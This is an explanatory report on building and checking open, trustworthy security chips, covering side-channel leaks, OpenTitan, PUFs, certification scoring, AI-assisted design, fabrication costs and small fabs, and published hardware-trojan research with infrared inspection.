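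In *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*, CrossBar's chief executive, Mark Davis (2026), answered that no current application uses the block. CrossBar included it for running encrypted programs from external memory, then dropped that feature. Davis added that nobody had demonstrated an attack and that this chip would be a harder target than the ones in the published experiments. Switching a gate takes roughly *CV*² of energy, its capacitance times the square of the voltage. By Davis's figures, that is 94 femtojoules at the 250 nm node of those experiments and 0.32 at 22 nm, about 300 times less. The chip can also skip clock ticks at random, which makes measurements harder to line up. Davis still agreed that domain-oriented masking would have been better.

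The energy argument is weaker than it looks because, as Davis concedes, an attacker can make up for a faint signal by taking more measurements, and much of the electrical noise from the rest of the chip shrinks along with the signal. The stronger defence is that the block cannot leak a key if no program gives it one. Publication came too late to repair the block, but because a stranger could read the code, developers who might have switched it on now know to avoid it. With a closed chip, they would have had to rely on the maker or a testing laboratory to tell them.

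### FPGAs, OpenTitan and Project Sovereign

Before the Baochip-1x, Huang built Precursor, a pocket device for keeping secrets. Its processor runs on an FPGA, where the file the owner loads later determines where the logic sits, so the chip maker cannot know this in advance. An ordinary chip's layout would show an attacker at the foundry which cells will hold the key. Owners can also rebuild the same processor with its parts in different places, so that a back door aimed at one arrangement does not work on another.

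That protection has gaps. The pins, the memory blocks and the circuit that loads the configuration never move, so an attacker could target those. The software that arranges the logic may also come from the chip's maker. As IOActive (2026) explains, an FPGA's flexibility requires many more transistors than a custom chip needs for the same function, which raises its power use and price. An FPGA also runs more slowly, because signals have to pass through configurable switches. Many users could accept that for signing messages.

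Google and its partners spent seven years on OpenTitan and run more than 40,000 tests every night. These tests exercise over 90% of the code, though exercising a line does not prove it correct. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, then attacked the finished chips with lasers and side-channel measurements. The institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* explains that other laboratories can rerun the tests with open-source tools, but does not list the weaknesses it found. The institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* says the work led to several hardening measures that will benefit later chips.

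*OpenTitan*, from lowRISC, the non-profit that looks after the project, warns that anyone making the chip still needs proprietary analogue and foundry blocks, including the source of randomness. lowRISC also states that the existing chips "are not open-market parts", so an individual can read far more of OpenTitan than of most security chips but cannot order one. The design is more useful to a company or government that fears depending on one supplier, which can take the RTL to another foundry and buy help with the move from lowRISC.

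Smaller makers may be able to borrow from this work. In May 2026, the industry standards body GlobalPlatform launched Pavona, a library of open security blocks and complete example designs (GlobalPlatform, 2026). One of the example designs has already been through TSMC's 3 nm process. Baochip and CrossBar are among Pavona's twelve founding members, and Davis hopes to use the library for cryptography that resists side-channel attacks, a protection CrossBar's AES block lacked.

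Project Sovereign, based in San Francisco, aims to let users check that a chip runs exactly as intended. Foresight Institute's *Project Sovereign* (2026) lists brain-computer interfaces among the intended uses. Project member Quintus Kilbourn previously worked on a similar effort at Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group. Flashbots' *Project T-TEE* set the goal that any sufficiently capable manufacturer should be able to make the chip, and that no single party, including the manufacturer, should be able to break its security.

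The planned chips would detect tampering and derive their keys from physical variation. If the factory loads a chip's key, anyone who keeps a copy can impersonate that chip. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by using tiny differences between circuits with identical layouts. One common kind uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Slight imbalances between a cell's transistors make it favour one value, so thousands of cells form a fingerprint. Some cells change between readings. If each had a 10% chance of changing, a reading of 256 cells would contain about 26 errors. The chip uses an error-correcting code to recover the same fingerprint every time, then computes the key from it.

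The key disappears when the power goes off, and the designers can publish the whole layout because it contains no secret. Tropic Square's *Device Integrity with TROPIC01* describes a chip already on the market that uses a PUF in this way. Flashbots considers PUFs essential for avoiding trust in the manufacturer, but they are not sufficient. A dishonest factory could read out the PUF's fingerprint during testing, or replace the PUF with a circuit that computes a fake fingerprint from the serial number, so the owner would still have to check that the chip matches its design.

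Tamper detection can also erase a chip's key after a false alarm. A server may then only need a new identity, but someone whose digital wallet holds the only copy of a key could lose everything in it. Huang points out that people can sometimes recover stolen property through the courts, but nobody can recover an erased key.

### Why an open chip can get a lower security score

Banks and governments seldom buy security chips without a certificate, commonly under an international standard called Common Criteria. Evaluators attack the chip and score the difficulty of each successful attack. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) sets out the method. An attack earns points for the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires, and for how much the attacker has to know about the chip. ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity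 agency, has adopted a version of the same rules. The bands appear in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026):

| Points | The chip resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |

A chip rates as "high", the top band, if the easiest attack on it scores above 30. Suppose the easiest attack on an open chip scores 28, which is moderate. If the same attack on a closed chip with an identical circuit also required confidential documents, and this added four points, the attack would score 32 and the closed chip would rate as high.

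Defenders of the rule can argue that it measures the work an attacker has to do, since confidential documents take effort to obtain, and that the delay is valuable. Huang calls the system "kind of crazy" but accepts that secrecy suits military equipment, where a few weeks' delay can decide a battle and the owner controls who has access to the hardware. He argues that bank cards and phones are different, because their makers hand them to millions of strangers and the secrets inside stay valuable for years.

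François-Xavier Standaert, a cryptographer who works on open implementations, objects that cryptographers trust ciphers because everyone can attack them in public, but abandon that principle when they build the hardware. In GlobalPlatform's announcement of Pavona, he says there is no clear evidence that closed implementations are more secure in the long term. A leak could remove the advantage of secrecy for every chip already sold. The score also omits the benefit of flaws that outsiders might find before the next version is manufactured.

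The disagreement is about how long a design is likely to stay secret compared with how long people will use the chip. The extra points for secrecy may reflect real protection in a bank card replaced every few years, but they are much harder to justify for an implant meant to last decades. Evaluators could show the difference by publishing a second score that assumes the attacker has the full design. An open chip can still reach the top band without the secrecy points if its circuits are strong enough, and OpenTitan's developers designed it with Common Criteria in mind.

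### What AI-assisted design makes cheaper

NYU Tandon estimates that a new state-of-the-art chip takes between a dozen and a few hundred engineers two to three years. In 2023 its researchers designed a small processor, QTcore-C1, by conversing with a language model, a method they called Chip Chat. They described what they wanted in English, the model wrote the RTL, and they refined it through further prompts. A factory then made the chip, and it worked. The researchers say this cut months of work to weeks. They used models of the GPT-4 generation, which are far behind those of 2026.

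Other tools from the group cover later steps. One explains layout errors in plain English and turns the designer's instructions into changes. Another generates thousands of versions of a design overnight and scores each for speed, size and power use. The group also trained VeriGen, a model that writes RTL and is small enough to run on a laptop, so designers can use it without depending on an AI company.

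AI can also help prove designs correct. An engineer writes a property as a formula, an AI searches for a proof, and a simple program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI. This could greatly help small open projects, which lack the resources for OpenTitan's years of testing. But a proof covers only the properties that engineers specify. A proof could show that CrossBar's AES block encrypts every message correctly, and the block could still leak the key through its power use unless the engineers had also modelled glitches.

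CrossBar kept its Arm processor because Arm's design had already worked in millions of products, while VexRiscv came with no guarantee beyond Huang's word. Cheaper design work would not have changed the company's mind. Huang observed that the open-source community would have had to promise to cover a $20 million bill in case the free processor had a fatal bug. An AI can reduce the chance of such a bug, but somebody still has to pay for the first batch of silicon.

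## Having the chip made

A finished layout is a file that a factory must turn into silicon, and the price depends mostly on how many people want the same chip. "A chip for every person" can mean four different things, and the cost per person ranges from well under a dollar to more than a million dollars, depending on which one its supporters intend.

### Four meanings of "a chip for every person"

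Everyone could own a chip of the same design, such as the Baochip-1x. The owners would split the cost of designing and testing it, and if one of them found a flaw, all the others would benefit from knowing about it. A shared design is enough for Buterin's near-term goal, because people need much the same thing from a chip that signs messages. The drawback is that one successful attack would work on everybody's chip.

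Everyone could also own the same chip and configure it to suit their needs, as FPGA buyers already do. The factory would still make a single design, and each person's version would cost almost nothing extra.

A more demanding idea is to give each person a chip with a unique layout, so that an attacker would have to study every layout separately. However, the owner would have no identical chip to compare it with, which would make tampering harder to detect. Each person's chip would also need its own mask set, or at least a share of one.

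Finally, each person or city could have a chip factory. Both txrx0000 and Stallman had something like this in mind. No outside foundry would see the layout or could refuse the order, but somebody would have to run the factory and keep it supplied.

### The cost of one chip

For a chip that comes from a foundry, the cost of each copy is

(design cost + mask set) ÷ number of copies + production cost of one chip

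The production cost of a chip is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) calculates this for a smart card chip. A wafer 300 mm across costs about €2,250 and yields about 6,100 working chips, so each one costs about 37 cents.

That number depends on the yield, the share of a wafer's dies that work. Commercial yields range from 30% to over 80%, according to *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026), which describes the production of a 130 nm chip for a particle detector. About 86% of the detector chips were fully functional, and another 4% worked except for minor faults in some input channels.

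Masks are much more expensive. Wong and Omid-Zohoor (2026), in *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle*, put the price of a full set at 28 nm above $1.1 million. The table below assumes that each chip then costs $1 to produce. One column is for a chip with a free design, where the customer pays only for the masks. The other is for a chip whose design and masks together cost $20 million, roughly what Huang expected Cramium to need to get its chip into production.

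| Copies | Cost per chip with a free design | Cost per chip with $20 million of design and masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $1,101 | $20,001 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.10 | $21 |

Publishing a design can save the next group most of the design cost, and AI may make new designs cheaper too, but neither lowers the cost of masks. A club that wanted a thousand copies of a free design at 28 nm would still pay more than $1,000 per chip. For a company selling a million chips, the masks would add little to the cost of each one.

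The same arithmetic rules out a separate 28 nm mask set for everyone. For about 8.2 billion people, the masks would cost about $9,000 trillion, not counting the wafers. The world produces goods and services worth very roughly $120 trillion a year, so the masks would cost about 75 years of its entire output.

Sharing masks would greatly reduce the cost. One exposure through a mask covers at most about 858 mm², enough for about 800 designs of 1 mm² each. Each person's share of the masks would then cost about $1,400. The total would be about $11 trillion, still nearly a tenth of the world's annual output.

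Copies of a common design would cost very little by comparison. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* estimates that a typical factory processes 5,000 to 8,000 wafers a week, or 30 to 49 million smart card chips. A single factory could make one for everybody on Earth in three to five years, for about €3 billion. People who want their chips to differ could get most of the benefit by configuring a common chip, which requires no new masks.

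### Shared runs and their prices

Groups that want a few hundred or a few thousand chips can join a shared production run. wafer.space, a Singapore company, sells slots on a 180 nm process at the foundry GlobalFoundries. On its second run, in 2026, $7,500 bought 1,000 bare dies of about 20 mm² each. The standard ring of contact pads around the edge leaves about 13 mm² for the circuit. For another $1,500, the company mounts the dies on small circuit boards, which brings the price to $9 per chip.

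A full-size slot in wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* costs $7,000 for early buyers and $8,000 for everyone else. A new quarter-size slot provides 1,000 dies of 4.9 mm² for $2,000 or $3,000. Earlier customers have made a processor that can run Linux, a replacement for the Z80 processor of the 1970s, and a small FPGA with an open design. The open FPGA could remove the main objection to configurable chips, that their silicon is closed. But it has only 480 lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, so for now it can hold only very small circuits.

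The slot price is low per chip, but someone who needs one chip still has to buy a thousand. Tiny Tapeout, a company that began as a project by Matt Venn and Uri Shaked, divides a slot into tiles and sells them individually. In the version sold through Efabless' *Tiny Tapeout*, a tile measured 160 by 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and had room for up to 1,000 standard cells. For a run that closed in September 2025, Tiny Tapeout (2025) charged €50 per tile, €100 for a board with the finished chip on it, and €25 for shipping, so a beginner could have a one-tile design made for €175.

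Every customer on a Tiny Tapeout run receives the same chip, which contains everyone's designs, and switches on the one they want to use. This works well for learning, but the chip would be a poor place to keep a secret key, because a few hundred strangers' circuits are on the same silicon.

Newer nodes cost much more to enter. Europractice, which organises shared runs for universities and companies, publishes prices per square millimetre and sets a minimum area. At its standard 2026 prices for GlobalFoundries processes, the smallest possible orders are:

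| Node | Price per mm² | Minimum area | Smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm, with an open PDK | €913 | 6 mm² | €5,478 |
| 28 nm | €12,430 | 4 mm² | €49,720 |
| 22 nm | €17,820 | 4 mm² | €71,280 |
| 12 nm | €27,500 | 4 mm² | €110,000 |

A square millimetre costs nearly 14 times as much at 28 nm as at 180 nm. If circuits shrank in proportion to the node names, a square millimetre at 28 nm would hold about 40 times as much logic, so each gate would be cheaper. A large design can be better value on the newer process, but a small group needs €50,000 before it can benefit.

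Subsidies lower the entry price but come with conditions. Wong and Omid-Zohoor describe a service from the California-Pacific-Northwest AI Hardware Hub, which pays for the whole mask set on a 28 nm run at TSMC and leaves users to pay only for wafers and any extra services. With the planned 20 to 25 projects, each would save about $50,000. Participants must be American organisations, sign a four-way confidentiality agreement and keep all the silicon in the United States. They must also plan to build something on top of the finished wafer, such as a sensor or a new kind of memory. These conditions would exclude, for example, an activist in Brazil who wanted to give away a security chip.

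### Waiting times and the closure of Efabless

Customers on shared runs wait a long time for their chips. According to dates published by Tiny Tapeout, its second run closed in December 2022 and shipped almost 14 months later. By 2024 the company had cut this wait to seven and a half months.

wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 1* promised to ship dies on 15 March 2026, a little over three months after designs were due. On 19 April, according to the log kept by wafer.space (2025), the staff were still sorting them. Ansell (2026), in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*, reported on 28 May that shipping had begun. GlobalFoundries had needed 12 weeks, about as long as the plan allowed, so much of the delay arose after the wafers left the foundry.

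For runs open or in production at the end of 2026, Tiny Tapeout estimates a turnaround of about six months through wafer.space, seven to ten months through the American foundry SkyWater, and a year or more at IHP in Germany. These estimates can slip. In September 2025 the company expected to ship one batch of SkyWater chips around April 2026, but it later listed July on its schedule. Long waits matter for security because correcting a flaw in the silicon takes another run. If a chip needs two corrections, the third version may arrive two years after the first design was finished.

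An intermediary can fail even when the foundry it uses is operating normally, as customers of Efabless learned in early 2025. Efabless, an American company, collected designs, placed them on shared runs at SkyWater and arranged packaging. It organised the first shared runs for open-source designs, which Google paid for. According to Google, these runs had 40 slots each and produced 360 designs from more than 600 submissions. Efabless closed after failing to complete a funding round it had been counting on.

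Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reports that, at the time of the shutdown, one batch of chips was waiting for packaging, another was still inside SkyWater's factory, and a third run was open for submissions. Tiny Tapeout did not know whether it would receive any of them and prepared to offer refunds. A new company, ChipFoundry, bought the batch awaiting packaging, and Tiny Tapeout shipped it in December 2025, almost 15 months after the run had closed. Tiny Tapeout cancelled the open run, and the batch in the factory, with 369 designs, still has no delivery date.

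Open designs made the recovery easier. Tiny Tapeout moved most of the stranded digital designs to a run at IHP, because software can turn the same RTL into a layout for another foundry. This did not work for analogue circuits and hand-drawn layouts. German taxpayers had paid for the IHP run, so nobody could buy the chips. Customers in the European Union and Switzerland could borrow them for up to two years, and everyone else had to test their designs remotely. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, offered another route but supplied only 40 dies per slot.

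Efabless had also kept prices low. Tiny Tapeout estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume to get the same price from SkyWater. In *We're live!*, Ansell (2025) says he started wafer.space to fill the gap. ChipFoundry now runs the SkyWater service. Small customers can therefore reach three foundries with open process design kits, in the United States, Germany and Singapore. If one intermediary fails, its customers will still lose time and perhaps money, but they will be able to use another.

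### Making chips in a garage or a classroom

To print each pattern on a chip, the maker coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and projects the pattern onto it. A chemical developer then washes away part of the film, and the next chemical or gas acts only where the silicon is bare. It may etch a groove, lay down metal or change how well the silicon conducts. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, but a simple transistor needs only about four patterns, few enough to do at home.

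Sam Zeloof made a chip with six transistors in a garage in 2018, while still at high school. The next design, the Z2, had 100 transistors with gates 10 µm long. The gate is the part that switches the current, and its length is a common measure of how advanced a process is. Zeloof points out in *Second IC :)* that Intel made its first processor, the 4004, with the same type of process. Zeloof used little equipment: a hotplate, a furnace, a microscope, a vacuum chamber for depositing metal and a homemade apparatus for projecting patterns.

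The transistors were good, but few of the chips worked completely. Zeloof made 15 and knew of at least one in which every transistor worked and at least two in which about 80% did, though testing was slow and he had no proper yield figure. If one chip in 15 works and its 100 transistors fail independently, each transistor works with probability *p*, where *p*¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, so *p* is about 97.3%. At that rate, the chance that all of the 4004's roughly 2,200 transistors would work is 0.973²²⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion. For half the 4004s to work, no more than about one transistor in 3,200 could be faulty. The calculation is rough, since real faults tend to cluster, but it shows why an amateur who can make one good transistor is still a long way from making a processor.

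Zeloof, Elio Bourcart and Alexander Hakim then started Hacker Fab, a project at Carnegie Mellon University to develop open designs for chipmaking tools. By late 2023 its laboratory had cost $70,000 and occupied 600 square feet, according to *Hacker Fab* (Bourcart and Hakim, 2023). Making a device took just under ten hours, half of which was spent evaporating metal onto the chip. About four hours were active work.

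The laboratory's most important tool is a stepper, a machine that projects a pattern onto one small area and then moves on to the next. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes one that anyone can build for about $3,000. The cheapest comparable commercial machine it mentions costs $100,000. An array of tiny mirrors from a video projector forms the pattern, so the stepper needs no mask. It can print details of 2 µm but aligns layers only to within 5 µm, so designers have to leave wide margins between parts in different layers. The Carnegie Mellon team has used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with gates as short as 5 µm, and groups at Waterloo and Irvine have built copies.

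According to Hacker Fab, there were seven such laboratories by March 2026. One of the project's goals, close to txrx0000's demand, is a chip factory in every city, each costing less than $10,000 and making chips with 1,000 transistors at 10 µm (Hacker Fab, 2024).

Japan's Minimal Fab has already made chips of about that size, with much more expensive equipment. It processes half-inch wafers one at a time in a row of identical cabinets, each 294 mm wide. The system is sealed, so it needs no cleanroom. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) gives the goal as a factory that needs a thousandth of the usual investment. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* gives the starting price as a few hundred million to several billion yen, or roughly $2 million to some tens of millions. Very few individuals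 could afford that, though a city could.

*Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reports that one of the agency's own circuit engineers operated the machines and made a working chip with about 1,000 transistors. Yokogawa repeated the work in 2021 and found that all of the roughly 1,000 transistors in its packaged chip worked. This is much better than Zeloof's result, although one prototype does not establish a yield. More recently, *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp*, by Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues, reported verified circuits at the 1,000-gate level. A simple gate takes about four transistors, so such a circuit would have somewhat more transistors than the 4004.

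| Project | Smallest gate or feature | Transistors made | Cost | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's Z2 | 10 µm | 100 per chip | $45 for 25 wafers, plus home equipment | At least 1 chip in 15 fully working |
| Hacker Fab, Carnegie Mellon | 5 µm | Hundreds of separate devices | $70,000 for the laboratory in 2023 | No figure given |
| Minimal Fab | 0.8 µm | About 1,000 per chip | About $2 million to tens of millions | All transistors worked in a 2021 prototype |

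Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal Fab Technology* gives the 0.8 µm figure and notes that conventional factories had reached it 30 years earlier. According to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*, the Japanese government is reviving the technology for education, and Hacker Fab was also set up mainly for teaching. Both are succeeding at teaching, but they are very far from letting people supply themselves with computers. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and even a modest security chip with some memory needs millions.

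Zeloof now works on small chip factories commercially. He and the chip architect Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi in 2022, and in July 2026 the company renamed itself Fab2 and moved its headquarters to Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (2026) reports that it has about 84 employees and makes its own pumps, valves, vacuum chambers and lithography machines. It intends to mass-produce factories that can turn a design into a chip within hours. The article gives no price or yield for these factories. It reports that Zeloof made features of about 300 nm in the garage, far smaller than the Z2's gates. If Fab2 succeeds, it could make a city factory realistic much sooner than the university projects will.

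### Drawing patterns with an electron beam

Fab2 plans to draw its patterns with a beam of electrons. A computer switches the beam on and off as it moves across a wafer coated with an electron-sensitive film. A new design would need only a new file, so making a unique chip for each person would no longer require a mask set. Zeloof tried this at home with a modified old electron microscope. The electronics that steered the beam were too coarse, and at first the beam never turned off fully, though a later version improved on that.

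The difficulty is that the beam draws one spot after another. In the 1990s Donald Tennant, a researcher in nanofabrication, compared many ways of making small patterns and found that speed fell steeply as the details became finer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives the relation as

*A* = *kR*⁵

where *A* is the area written per second, *R* is the size of the smallest detail and *k* was about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. For details of 100 nm, *A* is 4.3 × 100⁵, or 43 billion square nanometres per second. That is 0.043 mm², so one layer of a 20 mm² chip takes about 465 seconds. Halving the size of the details makes the job 2⁵ = 32 times slower.

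| Smallest detail | Time to draw one layer of a 20 mm² chip |
|---|---|
| 180 nm | 25 seconds |
| 100 nm | 8 minutes |
| 50 nm | 4 hours |
| 28 nm | 3 days |

A memory chip has about 25 such layers. If all of them needed details of 28 nm, drawing a single chip would take two and a half months. In practice only some layers are that fine, and machines have improved since 1995, so drawing a chip would take less time today. But the time still rises steeply as details get smaller, and even a machine ten times faster would need more than seven hours for each 28 nm layer.

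*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* explains the fifth power in two parts. Two of the five powers come from area, because halving the width of the dots means four times as many dots. The other three arise because electrons arrive at random, and each dot of film must undergo enough chemical changes to be reliably exposed. Suppose a dot undergoes *N* changes on average and fails if it undergoes fewer than *N*/2. The count varies randomly by about √*N*, and keeping failures down to around one in a billion means allowing for six times that variation. So *N*/2 must be at least 6√*N*, which gives *N* = 144. A smaller dot still needs an average of 144 changes, but halving its width leaves an eighth of the volume in which they can happen. The beam therefore has to stay on each dot eight times as long, so exposing the same area takes 4 × 8 = 32 times as long.

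A stronger beam would help, but electrons repel one another, which limits how many a machine can pack into a narrow beam. Using many beams at once also helps, though each still slows down as the dots shrink. Printing through a mask avoided the problem for decades because it exposes about 100 billion dots at once. A modern machine can print a layer on a whole 300 mm wafer in about 15 seconds. Mask makers use electron beams to draw the masks, but they can work slowly because the foundry prints from each mask thousands of times.

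Hacker Fab's projector is a compromise that uses about two million mirrors at once. It exposes 0.6 mm² in eight seconds. The industrial machine covers about 60,000 times as much area per second, in far finer detail.

For a small factory making simple chips, the beam need not be the main obstacle. At 180 nm, drawing 25 layers of a 20 mm² chip would take about ten minutes even at the 1995 speed. A city factory could in principle make each customer a different security chip at that node, but it would still have to master the other steps, from growing insulating layers a few nanometres thick to connecting millions of transistors without a broken wire. At the nodes used for AI chips, Tennant's relation implies that drawing each chip separately would be far too slow.

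Other builders of small factories have met the same limit. InchFab, an American startup that sells compact factories using small wafers, counts lithography as its main weakness, according to TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done*. Its co-founder, Mitchell Hsing, says the company can often match the prices of a conventional foundry using 8-inch wafers, but he was talking about specialised industrial and aerospace parts, which customers want in small numbers and made with older technology.

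### What the owner of a factory still has to buy

Zeloof's garage process depended on industry from the start. Depositing silicon for the gates normally requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas, so Zeloof bought wafers on which a factory had already deposited the necessary layers. They cost $45 for 25 on eBay, "essentially a lifetime supply". Most of the chemicals came from supermarkets or websites, including hydrofluoric acid in the form of rust remover. Photoresist was harder to get, because it could cost $8,000 a gallon and suppliers would not send even samples to a private address. Zeloof spent about two weeks trying to make some from a 1950s recipe and described the project as incomplete.

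Hacker Fab builds its own spin coater for $200, but its equipment list also includes a $17,400 plasma etcher, a $15,800 chip-testing station and $11,400 of vacuum pumps and gauges, all bought from manufacturers. Its stepper needs a mirror array from Texas Instruments, which is itself a microchip, so a group that built a factory to avoid relying on chipmakers would still need one of their chips to print patterns. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that the kit containing the array is often out of stock, and the substitute they found also uses a Texas Instruments mirror array.

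Some of these purchases create more dependence than others. An owner can store a lifetime's supply of wafers in a cupboard, and dozens of companies sell acids. Photoresist spoils, so the owner always needs a willing seller. Machines last for years, but the owner may need parts from the company that built them. Fab2's customers would depend on Fab2 for parts, and the OpenAI Startup Fund led that company's first large funding round. Small factories will probably have large backers, though an investor of this kind would not control what a customer made.

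Buyers can choose among several foundries at the older nodes. SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP offer open kits at 130 or 180 nm, so a group can move a digital design between countries at moderate cost, as Tiny Tapeout did. The choice narrows quickly at newer nodes. Europractice's shared runs below 20 nm include GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process and TSMC's 16 and 7 nm processes. Europractice warns that several of the TSMC runs are "extremely loaded" and that customers may have to join a waiting list.

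Only three companies make the most advanced chips in volume: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three print the finest patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so a few allied governments can decide who may make such chips.

Establishing another supplier takes years, even with ample funding. Japan launched Rapidus in 2022, with state backing and a process developed with IBM. According to TechSpot's *Japan Rapidus ramps up 2 nm chip plans* (2026), Rapidus had working 2 nm prototypes from a pilot line at the start of 2026. In March 2026, Tesla and SpaceX announced their own factory, Terafab, at a cost of up to $119 billion. If Terafab succeeds, it will be another source of advanced chips, but its owners will also be developing AI.

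## Checking the chip that is delivered

Whichever factory makes a chip, the buyer has to trust that it contains what was promised. Publishing the design does not remove that need for trust, because a chip has no equivalent of a program's fingerprint. Even if the complete mask set were published, the buyer would have no practical way to compare it with the chip. Huang adds on bunniestudios that a computer can check a program immediately before running it, which leaves an attacker almost no time to change it, while months may pass between a chip's last factory inspection and the first secret its owner stores on it. A tampered processor could also undermine software checks by reporting the correct fingerprint for the wrong program.

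*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) reports that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan in a real product. That is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone looks. Huang says that the public checks only the label, and that companies keep quiet about what they find inside chips because disclosure is bad for business. Sellers do, however, pass off one chip as another. In 2010, prosecutors charged the broker VisionTech with selling fakes, many of them destined for high-speed train brakes and military radar (Becker and colleagues, 2014).

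### From an extra memory block to a few transistors

In bunnie's *IRIS*, a 2024 talk he gave under his nickname, Huang ranked changes to a chip by the price of the tools needed to detect them:

| Change | Huang's example | Tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different chip under a false label | Ordinary counterfeits | Under $1,000 |
| An added block | A network chip with extra memory that records traffic | $1,000–10,000 |
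| 10 to 100 added logic cells | A processor that skips its memory protection | $10,000–100,000 |
| Changed wiring, with no added cells | A cipher weakened from 14 rounds to 2 | Over $1 million, or new methods |

The network chip would store a few kilobytes of traffic and send them out when it received a secret signal. Huang estimated that this attack would cost less than $300,000 up front, partly because anyone can get the basic design free or cheaply. The processor trojan is far smaller. RISC-V programs use one particular register, a small storage slot in the processor, almost entirely to store the point where they resume after a subroutine. If a program used that register as a memory address instead, the altered processor would let it read other programs' memory.

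The weakened cipher needs no extra logic. AES-256 encrypts data by sending it through the same circuit for 14 rounds, and a small change to the wiring could discard the results of all but two. The chip would still use the usual time and power and could still decrypt whatever it had encrypted. A test with a known key would expose the fault immediately, but if the key never leaves the chip, somebody would have to notice a weakness in the encrypted output.

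A trojan that waits for a secret signal usually needs a counter made of hundreds of gates. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, replaced the counter with a single gate containing capacitors, which store electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor of size *C*₁ at the supply voltage *V* shares its charge with a larger one of size *C*₂. If the larger one is at voltage *V*₀, it rises by

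Δ*V* = *C*₁(*V* − *V*₀) ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Suppose the larger capacitor is nine times the size of the smaller. Each switch then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the larger capacitor's voltage and *V*, and seven switches in quick succession raise that voltage above half of *V*. Charge constantly leaks away, so occasional switching never raises it that high. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit gives the running program full control of the processor.

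The team fabricated an open processor, the OR1200, with this trojan inside. An ordinary user's program could trigger it, but a varied set of benchmark programs did not trigger it by accident. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification makes it easier to choose which wire to tap. Openness therefore somewhat helps a dishonest factory as well as inspectors.

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that works below the level of gates, by changing how transistors are doped. Doping adds impurities to silicon to determine how it conducts. Using the wrong type in parts of a transistor can fix a circuit's output at 1 or 0 without changing any wire or visible shape. They applied this to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator makes each number by encrypting a 128-bit value under a 128-bit key, both of which should be unpredictable. The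 trojan fixes the whole key and 96 bits of the value, so an attacker has to try only 2³² possibilities, about 4 billion, instead of 2¹²⁸.

This requires changing 4 of the 32 transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or about 900 in total. The output still passed the standard statistical tests, because encryption turns even slightly different inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The generator also tests itself when it starts, by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. An attacker can pass this test by trying a few billion choices for the fixed bits in simulation until one gives the right checksum. In a second design, Becker and colleagues altered two gates of a cipher circuit. In simulation, the circuit still computed every result correctly, but for certain inputs those gates drew nearly twice the normal power, which leaked the key.

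An attacker has to hide a trojan from both microscopes and tests, and these aims conflict. A complicated trigger makes the trojan unlikely to go off during testing but takes more circuitry, which an inspector might see. Doping changes are almost invisible, but they can only alter circuits that already exist, so it is hard to give them a complicated trigger. The A2 trojan is dangerous because its trigger is unlikely to go off during testing and needs very little circuitry.

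### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang's infrared method, which he calls IRIS (infra-red, *in situ*), lets owners examine the chip they will use while it is soldered to its board. Silicon absorbs photons that have enough energy to free an electron, about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon of green light carries twice that, so a chip looks opaque. Longer wavelengths carry less energy, and beyond about 1,100 nm the light passes through the silicon.

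Ordinary camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they stop responding at about the wavelengths where the chip becomes transparent. The method works in a narrow overlap at about 1,050 nm, where the chip is clear enough and the camera still detects some light. Huang estimates that at 1,000 nm a sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about a hundredth of normal, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for that.

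An owner can remove the infrared-blocking filter from an inspection camera, which costs about $180 according to Huang, and shine small infrared lamps on the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera. The front of the chip faces the circuit board. Even if it were exposed, photographing it would be less useful because a grid of power wires usually covers everything underneath.

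The method works only on phone chips with a bare back and on larger "flip-chip" packages, which mount the die face down, if no paint or film covers the silicon. A thin, polished back gives clearer pictures. The wafer must also be lightly doped, as TSMC's are. Huang says the heavily doped wafers Intel uses scatter too much light. A manufacturer that wants customers to inspect its chips therefore has to choose its wafers and packaging accordingly.

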